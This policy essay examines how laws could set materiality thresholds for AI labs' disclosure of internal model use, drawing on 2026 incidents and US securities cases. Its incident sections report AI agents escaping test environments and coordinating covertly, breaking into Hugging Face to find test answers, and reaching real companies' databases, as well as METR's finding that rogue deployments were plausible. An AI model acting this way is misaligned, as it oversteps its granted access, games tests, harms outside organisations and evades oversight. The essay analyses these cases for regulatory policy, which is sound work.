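# Materiality thresholds for disclosing internal use of frontier AI systems

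## Internal use of frontier AI and how a disclosure threshold works

AI companies use their most capable models internally, often weeks or months before anyone outside can, and outsiders learn little about this use. A disclosure threshold is the part of a law or policy that determines which of these internal uses a company must report, to whom, and how soon. A materiality threshold is a disclosure threshold based on importance, so the company must report only the uses that matter. Defining what matters is hard here because the systems change from week to week and the company understands them far better than whoever reads its report.

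A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A legal definition has to be easier to check. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

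Judging from public information, the companies use these models mostly to write software. At Google, AI generates 75 percent of new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at the company now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Some of this work helps build the next model. Companies often use new models for AI research internally before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

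AI developers have access to their models before the public does, but the length of this head start varies. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

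The version of a model that a company uses internally can also differ from the version it sells. Companies often use "helpful-only" models for research, which comply with any request because they lack the training that makes a public model refuse. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff can also give an internal system permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching a training run. There is little public evidence of how often companies do this. The concern is that a system pursuing goals its developer never intended, or an employee with bad intentions, could corrupt the training of later models, use the model's abilities for an attack, or copy out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

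### Two meanings of internal deployment

Internal deployment, in the broad sense, means using an AI system inside the company that developed it, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper's definition is nearly the same. The two senses are easy to confuse. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) first describes a provider that makes a model available for use within its own organisation, and in the next sentence a provider that uses it *only* there.

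Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the exclusive definition. They consider a model internally deployed when its developer uses it for privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating models. They argue that for most of the concerns, it doesn't matter whether customers can buy the same model, since outsiders want to know how much autonomy the system has and what controls surround it. They would call models used only internally "unreleased models" and study their special risks separately.

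The choice of definition can determine whether OpenAI's use of Codex counts as internal deployment. OpenAI sells Codex, a coding agent, and has disclosed that its research team used it to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. If customers can also buy the version doing that work, its use clearly counts under the privileged-task definition but not under the exclusive definition, even though it is helping to produce its own successor. Delaney and colleagues take a middle position and count a released model only if the company runs it internally with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters, so for them the answer would depend on what OpenAI's researchers had allowed Codex to access.

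(Stix and colleagues have a partial way out. They define an AI *system* as the model plus such things as its prompts and the databases it draws on, so Codex wired into OpenAI's private tools might count as a separate system that no outsider can use. A company's lawyers could argue that either way.)

Conversely, a use can be internal under the exclusive definition without being a privileged task. Kwon and Casper worry about a company that runs a powerful unreleased system over its users' personal data to make its product more engaging. This isn't a privileged task because it doesn't shape the company's AI research. Charnock and colleagues reply that an unreleased model will very likely do privileged work as well, so the privileged-task definition would still cover it. That seems right for an AI lab, but less certain for a social media company that also trains frontier models.

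The broad sense is the better starting point for disclosure, because a system with direct access to a training run does not become less dangerous when the company starts selling it. But at a company where AI writes most of the code, the broad sense counts a large part of ordinary engineering as internal deployment. The definition then excludes very little, so what must be disclosed depends almost entirely on the threshold.

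### Why outsiders see so little

Outsiders can learn about a released model even if its developer doesn't want them to. Customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Customers also build products on it, which gives the developer a reason to keep each version stable enough to assess. With an internal system, outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them and what employees leak.

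Kwon and Casper reviewed the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and a US federal bill, and found the same three gaps in all of them. First, their scope is unclear. The state laws, for instance, require a review of risks before a company uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the term. Second, assessment happens at fixed points while the systems keep changing. A developer may assess a system in January, then fine-tune it daily and add new tools throughout February. By March the system may be substantially different, even though no single change seemed worth reporting. Third, regulators can't know what systems exist. A regulator must establish that a company and its system fall under the law before it can demand information, but the facts that would establish this (training compute, capabilities, actual use) are the information it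 lacks.

A disclosure duty is an attempt to break that circle by making the company speak first. How well it works depends on the details.

### The seven parts of a threshold

Setting a disclosure threshold involves seven choices, only one of which is a number, so two laws with the same number can differ on the other six. The proposal by Delaney and colleagues is a useful example because it makes all seven choices. It relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

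| Choice | Answer in Delaney and colleagues' proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Whom and what the duty covers | Frontier developers, for internal systems that pose more risk than anything they have released |
| What triggers a report | A change or serious incident that undermines the last safety case; failing that, three months since the last report |
| How to measure the trigger | Evidence on whether the system, or an insider using it, has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm |
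| Who decides whether the trigger has fired | The developer |
| How fast the report is due | Within 14 days when the safety case no longer holds |
| Who receives it | The regulator; the public may get a redacted summary |
| How much detail it contains | More, the larger the rise in capability or risk since the last report |

Whether an improvement triggers disclosure depends on the baseline. Suppose the trigger is a 5 percent improvement on some test, and the company makes ten successive changes that each improve the score by 2 percent. No change meets the threshold when compared with the previous version, but the third does when compared with the last reported version. After all ten, the score is about 22 percent higher than at the start. Delaney and colleagues want a quarterly report partly as a backstop against small changes that add up.

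The fourth row may matter most. In nearly every existing scheme, the company itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold. Kwon and Casper criticize the EU's code of practice for this, because the duty to reassess a model depends on the provider having grounds to believe that its earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined". A provider that describes each change as minor may never trigger that duty.

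The last two rows conflict. A detailed public report could show competitors where a company is putting its computing power, or a would-be saboteur how its monitoring works. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest high-level summaries for the public and fuller reports for regulators or trusted outside evaluators. But even confidential reports can be hard to check. The California and New York laws require confidential summaries of risk assessments, not the underlying data, so a regulator has to take the company's description largely on trust.

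Reports fall into three types, depending on what triggers them and when they are due. A *periodic report* is due on fixed dates. It is simple to enforce because anyone can see that a deadline has passed, but it may arrive two months after an important event. A *material-change report* is due soon after an important change. Its information is more current, but it depends on the company noticing the change and admitting that it is important. An *incident report* follows a specified kind of failure. It covers the failure but not the months of normal operation before it, which Kwon and Casper regard as the basic limit of incident reports. Charnock and colleagues would combine the first two types, with a report at every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, though they concede that someone still has to define "significant".

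Another option is to tie disclosure to product releases by adding a section on internal use to the document that developers already publish with a new model. This takes little extra work, but it would miss any internal work that did not feed into the released model, and it would not cover models that are never released.

### Bright lines and standards

A disclosure trigger can be a bright-line threshold, meaning a number or a yes-or-no fact, such as 10^26 operations or whether a system can change training code. It can also be a standard, a term that requires judgement, such as "significant", "extensively" or the "material" of US securities law. Legal scholars have long debated this choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats it as a question of who works out what the law requires, and when. Lawmakers who write a precise rule do that work in advance. If they write a standard,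 they leave the work to the people who must guess what it requires of them and to the adjudicator who later applies it to their conduct. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

It isn't obvious whether a rule or a standard suits frontier AI better. Only a few companies train such models, so few would benefit from the work of drafting a careful rule, which favours a standard. But each of those companies changes its internal systems constantly, and under a standard someone has to judge every change.

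Either form can miss important changes or produce too many reports about unimportant ones. Suppose a developer makes 200 changes to its internal systems in a quarter, and 10 of them raise the risk enough that a regulator would want to know. The law requires a report whenever a change increases the computing power a system uses by more than a set percentage. At a threshold of 5 percent, say, 80 changes require a report, including 9 of the important ones. The regulator misses only one important change but receives 71 reports it didn't need. At 50 percent, only 12 changes require a report, and 4 of them are important, so the regulator has less to read but misses six important changes. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Even a very low threshold can miss important changes, because removing a safety filter or giving a system access to training code may need no extra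 computing power.

If a duty to report "significant" changes replaced the number, a developer that judged significance exactly as the regulator would might file ten reports, all worth reading. If it persuaded itself that half of those changes were routine, it would file only five. Those would also be worth reading, but the regulator could not tell from them that five others were missing. This is the main objection to standards in a field where the regulator has no other source of information. With a badly placed bright line, an outsider can at least work out how the rule fails by reading the law.

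Kwon and Casper describe the same trade-off for internal AI. Triggers based on what a system does (whether the company relies on its work, whether it reaches sensitive infrastructure, whether it runs with reduced safeguards) target the relevant risks, but regulators cannot easily check them. A mechanical trigger, such as a cap on the total computing power a system has used in operation, is harder to game but may have little to do with risk.

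Laws usually mix the two forms. SB 53 uses numbers to define which companies it covers, with the 10^26 threshold and, for its heavier duties, annual revenue above $500 million. It describes the internal use with the word "extensively". The numbers will need updating as training methods change. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

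## What came to light in 2026 about AI used inside the labs

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of staff using a powerful model well before its developer announced it. Early signs during training suggested to Anthropic that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours testing an early version's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before giving staff wide access. According to the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic later published about the model, the company wanted assurance that the model wouldn't do damage when interacting with internal infrastructure. The model passed, and Anthropic opened it to internal use on 24 February.

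The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged the model's most concerning actions appeared only in monitored internal use, after a day of testing had failed to reveal them. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so Anthropic's staff worked with a riskier model than any partner later received.

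Anthropic's tests also showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company announced this on 7 April and gave the model only to a small group of partners, for defensive work. By then the model had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities in about a month of tests, and 99 percent were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

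Some officials probably knew a little earlier. Before the announcement, Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined risks including hacking and loss of control. The company's summary of the testing gives no dates, so it is unclear whether governments learned of the model's hacking ability in early March or in the first week of April.

A few government testers therefore waited somewhat less than the six weeks everyone else waited for the announcement. Even six weeks is short by the standards of most reporting systems. If a law had required a report every 90 days from the start of internal use, the first one could have arrived as late as 25 May, seven weeks after Anthropic's public announcement.

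The main materiality threshold in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy depends on release. When the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Risk Reports also cover internal models, but only those that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The February 2026 Risk Report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release, so the most detailed public evidence about it exists because the company chose to go beyond its usual practice.

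Anthropic staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average, a figure that Charnock and colleagues cite as a sign that labs can share such numbers. The figure is hard to interpret. When METR reviewed the February report, it warned that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic also concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research, compressing two years of progress into one, though it held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". A disclosure rule based on reported productivity would probably have covered the model, but one based on Anthropic's judgment of the pace of research would not have.

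### METR's review of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, gave outsiders a broader view. METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Mythos Preview was in internal use for nearly three weeks of that period, but the report's executive summary does not identify the models METR tested.

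Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have made them highly robust against efforts to shut them down.

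METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public text, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. However, all of them saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

The companies had other ways to limit what came out. Any of them could leave the exercise silently before approving the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, so the option may not have mattered this time, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it reported none beyond those it had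 flagged in the text. In effect, METR applied its own materiality standard, and it called the decision a subjective judgment. It also admitted that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

That last admission weakens the report as a model for mandatory disclosure more than the redactions do, because a regulator with legal powers doesn't need to be invited back. Still, someone other than the company judged what was relevant, which is rare in this field. METR also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, where one of its researchers tested the company's systems for monitoring internal agents and, as Charnock and colleagues note, found several new vulnerabilities.

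METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that periodically reviewing a whole company is more promising than the current practice of assessing a single model at its public release. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems during hacking tests. Developers run these tests to measure what a model can do, so they often switch off the safeguards that a public version would have. The test environment is supposed to keep the model from reaching outside systems.

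OpenAI's case was the most serious. In May and June it was training several research models that it did not intend to release. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents in a shared internal system, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The people who led the response repaired the system without understanding how the agents had been communicating, and the hacking tests resumed.

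On 11 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets, to look for answers to a test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible (Willison, 2026). OpenAI received an alert from its monitoring on 19 July, connected the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

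When OpenAI knew about the unauthorised internet access depends on whose knowledge counts. If a company knows something as soon as one of its teams does, OpenAI knew in late May. If it knows only when the people responsible for incidents understand what happened, the date is 20 July. OpenAI was very late measured from May, but very fast measured from July. A law that starts its deadline when a company "becomes aware" of an incident has to specify which definition applies, and the second rewards companies whose teams don't share information with each other.

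The details also came out in stages. In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the most capable model involved as "pre-release" and did not mention what the agents had done in May. A week later it clarified that the model was an internal research prototype, never meant for public release, and added that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 5 August OpenAI disclosed two more cases of models escaping tests. OpenAI published the full technical report on 26 August, alongside a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

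OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude had not broken out of its test environment. A misunderstanding about the set-up between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had left an internet connection open, although Claude's instructions said there was none. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

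The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third.

Meta's case, by contrast, came out through a press report. On 5 August The Information published Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which relied on people familiar with the matter and reported that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to the Reuters story in Shepparton News. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party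 Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular had notified Meta of the incident. Meta did not name the affected company or disclose whether the model had exposed any data.

Meta also did not say when it had discovered the activity. On 7 August the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to its chief executive to ask for a time-stamped account, including when Meta detected the activity, when it told the affected organisation, and whether it had notified any federal agency. An incident report would normally contain these facts.

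The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 5 August that agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised actions online. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The tests show that an outside body with access to the models can find such behaviour without waiting for a developer to report it, although they did not involve internal use by a lab.

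It isn't clear that the labs' incidents count as internal deployment either. The privileged-task definition covers a model that evaluates other models, but in these incidents the model was being evaluated. A company could argue that it had not yet put the system to work, so a duty to report on internal deployment didn't apply. Blunt Rochester's letter instead treats the incidents as a risk of deploying pre-release models internally, "even when strictly for testing and evaluation". The senator's reading makes more sense for disclosure, because an agent that can reach the internet can do the same damage during a test as during ordinary work, and the test versions had fewer safeguards.

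### Published figures and unreleased models

*AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that leading labs made two separate disclosures in mid-September about AI's growing role in building its own next version. Labs had been volunteering figures on this subject for some time, but those figures are hard to compare. Google's 75 percent is a share of new code, while Anthropic's fourfold gain is an average of staff's self-reported productivity gains. OpenAI has disclosed that before the July incident it monitored its agents' reasoning in "a significant majority" of internal coding use, which is information about safeguards.

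Because each company chose what to measure and when to publish, an outsider can't tell from these numbers whether one lab has automated more of its research than another, or whether a given lab sped up between spring and autumn. Charnock and colleagues suggest more comparable measures, such as the share of computing power for running models that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication, or the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. Either would be less striking than "four times as productive" but much more useful to a regulator who receives it every quarter.

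The incidents also revealed models that outsiders might otherwise never have heard of. OpenAI's research prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's strongest models at the time, and OpenAI described the prototype as more capable. The company deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. One of Anthropic's three incidents involved an "internal research test model" that was newer than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

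Labs rarely announce a model's dangerous abilities before release, but OpenAI did so in August with Astra, another of its models. It disclosed that Astra had reached a critical threshold in the company's safety framework because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. The disclosure was close to a material-change report triggered by a capability threshold. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged when the model had reached it and chose when to announce it, all while under heavy public pressure over Hugging Face.

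### Volunteered, leaked or required

The delays look quite different depending on whether one counts from the event or from the company's discovery of it.

| What outsiders learned | Time from event to public disclosure | Time from company's discovery to public disclosure | How it came out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview | 42 days | 42 days | Anthropic volunteered it |
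| OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in May | More than two months | More than two months, counting from the first team to notice | OpenAI volunteered it after the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 10 days | 1 day | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI volunteered its role |
| Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems | At least three months for the earliest | 6 days | Anthropic volunteered it after OpenAI's announcement |
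| A Meta model had breached another company | Undisclosed as of 7 August | Undisclosed as of 7 August | Sources leaked it; Meta confirmed it |

A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after discovery. In Anthropic's July case, that was six days out of three months or more, so even a 24-hour deadline would have made little difference. A duty to check test records regularly would have helped far more. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic already knew what its own staff were using, so a deadline could have removed most of the delay.

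OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered information, but in different circumstances. By the time OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so only OpenAI's role was still unknown. Anthropic had a freer choice because the organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, and it could probably have kept quiet for longer. Meta's case suggests that without outside detection or a willing company, the public may depend on a leak.

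The law does not appear to have required any of these disclosures. LawAI, a legal research group, suggested early on that OpenAI might have had no duty to disclose the Hugging Face incident, though it noted that some crucial facts weren't yet public. On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Most of the critical safety incidents the law defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

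The state used its legal powers only afterwards, when California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). A subpoena can extract far more detail than a standard report, but the attorney general had to know about the incidents before issuing one.

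## Materiality in US securities law

No law appears to have required the labs' disclosures in 2026, so each lab decided for itself which facts were important enough to publish. Public companies regularly face a similar decision under US securities law, where the term for "important enough" is "material". Courts have been defining that term for more than half a century, in cases about a mine, two mergers, a cold remedy and a fuel depot.

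Most of these cases concern Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. The rule bans false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling a security. It also bans leaving out a material fact if that makes a company's other statements misleading. Since neither ban covers immaterial facts, a court has to decide which facts are material.

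### A drill hole in Ontario

On 12 November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur finished its first test hole at a site near Timmins, Ontario. Its chief geologist estimated by eye that the core averaged 1.15 percent copper and 8.64 percent zinc over 599 feet. None of the company's experts had ever seen or heard of a comparable first hole.

The company wanted to buy the surrounding land, so its president ordered the exploration team to tell nobody, including other directors. The team hid the hole and deliberately drilled a barren one nearby. Over the next four and a half months, insiders and people they had tipped off increased their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235. They also bought 12,300 calls, which are options that pay off if the share price rises. On 16 April 1964 the company announced a find of at least 25 million tons of ore. The shares closed at about $17 on the day drilling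 began and about $36 on the day of the announcement, and sold for about $58 a month later.

The SEC sued, and the trial judge decided that the drilling results weren't material until 9 April, because one drill core does not prove that a mine exists. The Second Circuit reversed that decision in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968) and held that the results from the first hole were material as soon as the geologist had estimated its contents. The court explained that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is, balanced against how large it would be for the company. In November 1963 a mine was far from certain, but the chance was "more than marginal" and the mine would have been enormous.

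The court also considered the insiders' own trades. Some insiders had never before bought calls, or even the company's stock. The court described their trading as "the only truly objective evidence" of how important the discovery was. Regulators could use an AI lab's conduct in a similar way, because they can check it without relying on the lab's opinion of its own model. For example, a lab's staff may disagree about how much a new model matters, but Anthropic acted as though Mythos Preview mattered a lot when it held back wide access for an unprecedented 24-hour test.

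The Second Circuit considered it legitimate for the company to keep the drilling results secret while it bought land, but faulted the people who traded. Anyone who knew about the hole had to disclose it or not trade, and since they weren't free to disclose it, they could not trade. (The claim against the company itself concerned a gloomy press release on 12 April, and the court sent that question back to the trial judge.) So for five months the company knew a material fact and had no general duty to announce it.

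### How important is important enough

In a dispute over a merger vote, the Supreme Court addressed how important a fact must be to count as material, which weighing probability against magnitude does not determine. In 1969 National Industries bought 34 percent of the voting stock of TSC Industries and placed several of its executives on TSC's board. The board then approved a merger with National, and the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint proxy statement, the document that asks for their votes. According to Quimbee's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.*, National's president had become chairman of TSC's board and its executive vice president chaired TSC's executive committee. The proxy statement left out both positions. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over these and other omissions.

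In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's vote. Put another way, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion replaced "might" with "would" in the appeals court's test, which had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

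The Court chose the stricter word partly because it worried that if almost anything could be material, managers who feared lawsuits would report even trivial information, and shareholders would have trouble finding the facts that mattered. The Court then reversed a ruling that the omissions were material as a matter of law. Shareholders already knew about National's 34 percent stake and its nominees on the board, so the two omitted job titles might not have told them much more about its influence.

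The "total mix" test makes materiality depend on what readers already know. Outsiders know so little about internal deployment that almost any accurate fact about it would significantly alter the mix. If a legislature copied the test into an AI law unchanged, the test would therefore exclude little information, contrary to the Court's intent.

### Weighing probability against magnitude

Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From September 1976 it discussed a possible merger with a larger company, Combustion Engineering. During 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued because they had missed the higher price.

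Basic wanted a bright line, under which merger talks become material only when the two sides agree in principle on the price and structure of the deal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al.* (1988) rejected it. The Court considered three arguments for such a line:

- **Early talks often collapse, so news of them could mislead investors.** The Court replied that investors can understand that a merger may not happen. It quoted another judge's remark that the argument "assumes that investors are nitwits".
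- **Companies need secrecy while they negotiate.** The Court did not decide whether secrecy helps shareholders. It considered the argument irrelevant to materiality, because a company's wish to keep something quiet has no bearing on whether investors would find it important. Secrecy belongs to the separate question of when a company must speak.
- **A bright line is easier to follow.** The Court agreed, but held that this did not justify excluding information that investors would care about. If one fact always settles the matter, the rule must cover too much or too little.

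The second reply is useful for AI disclosure. A lab's need for secrecy may be a reason to send a report to a regulator instead of the public, or to delay publication, but it doesn't make the information less important.

The appeals court had held that Basic's denial of the merger talks was enough to make them material. The Supreme Court rejected this too, because a company can make a false statement about something trivial.

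The Court adopted the balancing test from *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, which weighs an event's probability and magnitude. To judge the probability of a merger, courts should look for signs of interest at the top of the companies, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment banks and actual negotiations. To judge its magnitude, they should look at the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price.

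Basic's shares traded at $20 around the time of the first denial, according to the partial dissent in FindLaw's text of the case. A shareholder who knew then that a merger would pay $46 would have expected a gain of $26 a share, compared with $2 a share from a hypothetical supply contract.

| Event | Gain per share if it happens | Probability | Probability times gain | As a share of the $20 price |
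| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merger, first conversations | $26 | 5% | $1.30 | 6.5% |
| Merger, serious negotiation | $26 | 40% | $10.40 | 52% |
| Contract, first conversations | $2 | 5% | $0.10 | 0.5% |
| Contract, nearly signed | $2 | 90% | $1.80 | 9% |

Early merger talks matter 13 times as much to the shareholder as early contract talks. The contract would need a 65 percent probability to matter as much as a merger with a 5 percent chance. This is why the Court agreed with an earlier appeals ruling that a merger in which a small company ceases to exist can become material sooner than a lesser deal, even though most early merger talks fail.

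The Court did not require anyone to multiply probability by magnitude, and it set no cut-off. An investor who cares about expected gains above $1 a share would want to know about the merger once its probability reached about 4 percent. With a $2 threshold, that probability would be about 8 percent. In a footnote reproduced on FindLaw, the Court quoted an SEC advisory committee's view that materiality is "judgmental in nature" and cannot be reduced to a numerical formula.

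### A few reports of lost smell

Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy. Its nasal sprays made up 70 percent of product revenues, according to Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. The company received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. Nine people had sued in four cases, and researchers had presented findings on the problem at a conference (Gibson Dunn, 2011). Matrixx kept the reports from investors and publicly called any suggestion of a link between Zicam and loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading".

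When investors sued, Matrixx proposed another bright line. It argued that reports of side effects could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning too many to plausibly attribute to chance. The trial court accepted this argument, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders*.

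The Court reasoned that a reasonable investor might act on reports that fall short of statistical significance, since doctors and the US drug regulator sometimes do, as Ericson and Brandt (2011) explain in *High Court Rejects 'Statistical Significance' as Materiality Test for Pharma Securities Fraud*. Not every complaint was material, because some users of a widely taken drug will lose their sense of smell for unrelated reasons. The Court required "something more" than the mere existence of reports, and this could come from their source, content and context.

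AI incidents can also be serious even when they are rare. Claude reached real systems in six test runs, about 0.004 percent of those Anthropic reviewed. A threshold based on the failure rate would have excluded all six, even though one reached a production database.

### Material facts and the duty to disclose them

Even if the reports about Zicam were material, Matrixx had to disclose them only because its public statements would otherwise have been misleading. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* says the Court emphasised this point. If Matrixx had said nothing that the reports undercut, about its product's safety or anything else, Rule 10b-5 would not have required it to disclose them.

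The Court took this further in 2024 in a case about Macquarie Infrastructure, which owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with about 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent sulphur limit for ship fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41 percent.

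In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. The appeals court held that breaking Item 303 was enough for a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that it was not.

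The Court distinguished a *pure omission*, in which a company says nothing about a subject, from a *half-truth*, in which it says something accurate but omits an important qualification. A child who eats a whole cake makes a pure omission if he keeps quiet, and tells a half-truth if he tells his parents only that he had dessert. The relevant part of Rule 10b-5 covers omissions that make the "statements made" misleading, so the company must first have made a statement. The Court noted that Congress knew how to impose liability for pure omissions, because another law makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document they file when they offer securities to the public.

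The Court did not decide whether Macquarie's actual statements were half-truths. It also pointed out that the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself. The position after the case looks roughly like this:

| Situation | Does a material fact have to come out? | Who can act if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company has said nothing relevant, and no rule requires disclosure | No | Nobody, on this ground |
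| Silence makes something the company said misleading | Yes | The SEC and investors |
| A periodic report must include the fact, but the company omits it without making any statement misleading | Yes | The SEC, but not investors under this part of Rule 10b-5 |
| A registration statement must include the fact | Yes | The SEC and investors |
| An insider wants to trade on the fact | The insider must disclose it or refrain from trading | The SEC and, in some cases, investors |

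Materiality limits disclosure duties that other rules create. In securities law, those duties come from the rules on registration statements and periodic reports, and from Form 8-K, which lists events that companies must report quickly, including material cyber incidents. An AI law that defined "material internal deployment" would have very little effect unless it also required someone to report such deployments.

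The half-truth rule can also discourage voluntary disclosure. A lab that publishes one impressive figure about its internal use of AI takes on a legal risk if the figure misleads investors without more context, and a cautious lawyer may well recommend avoiding that risk by publishing nothing. This is another reason to have an explicit duty to disclose.

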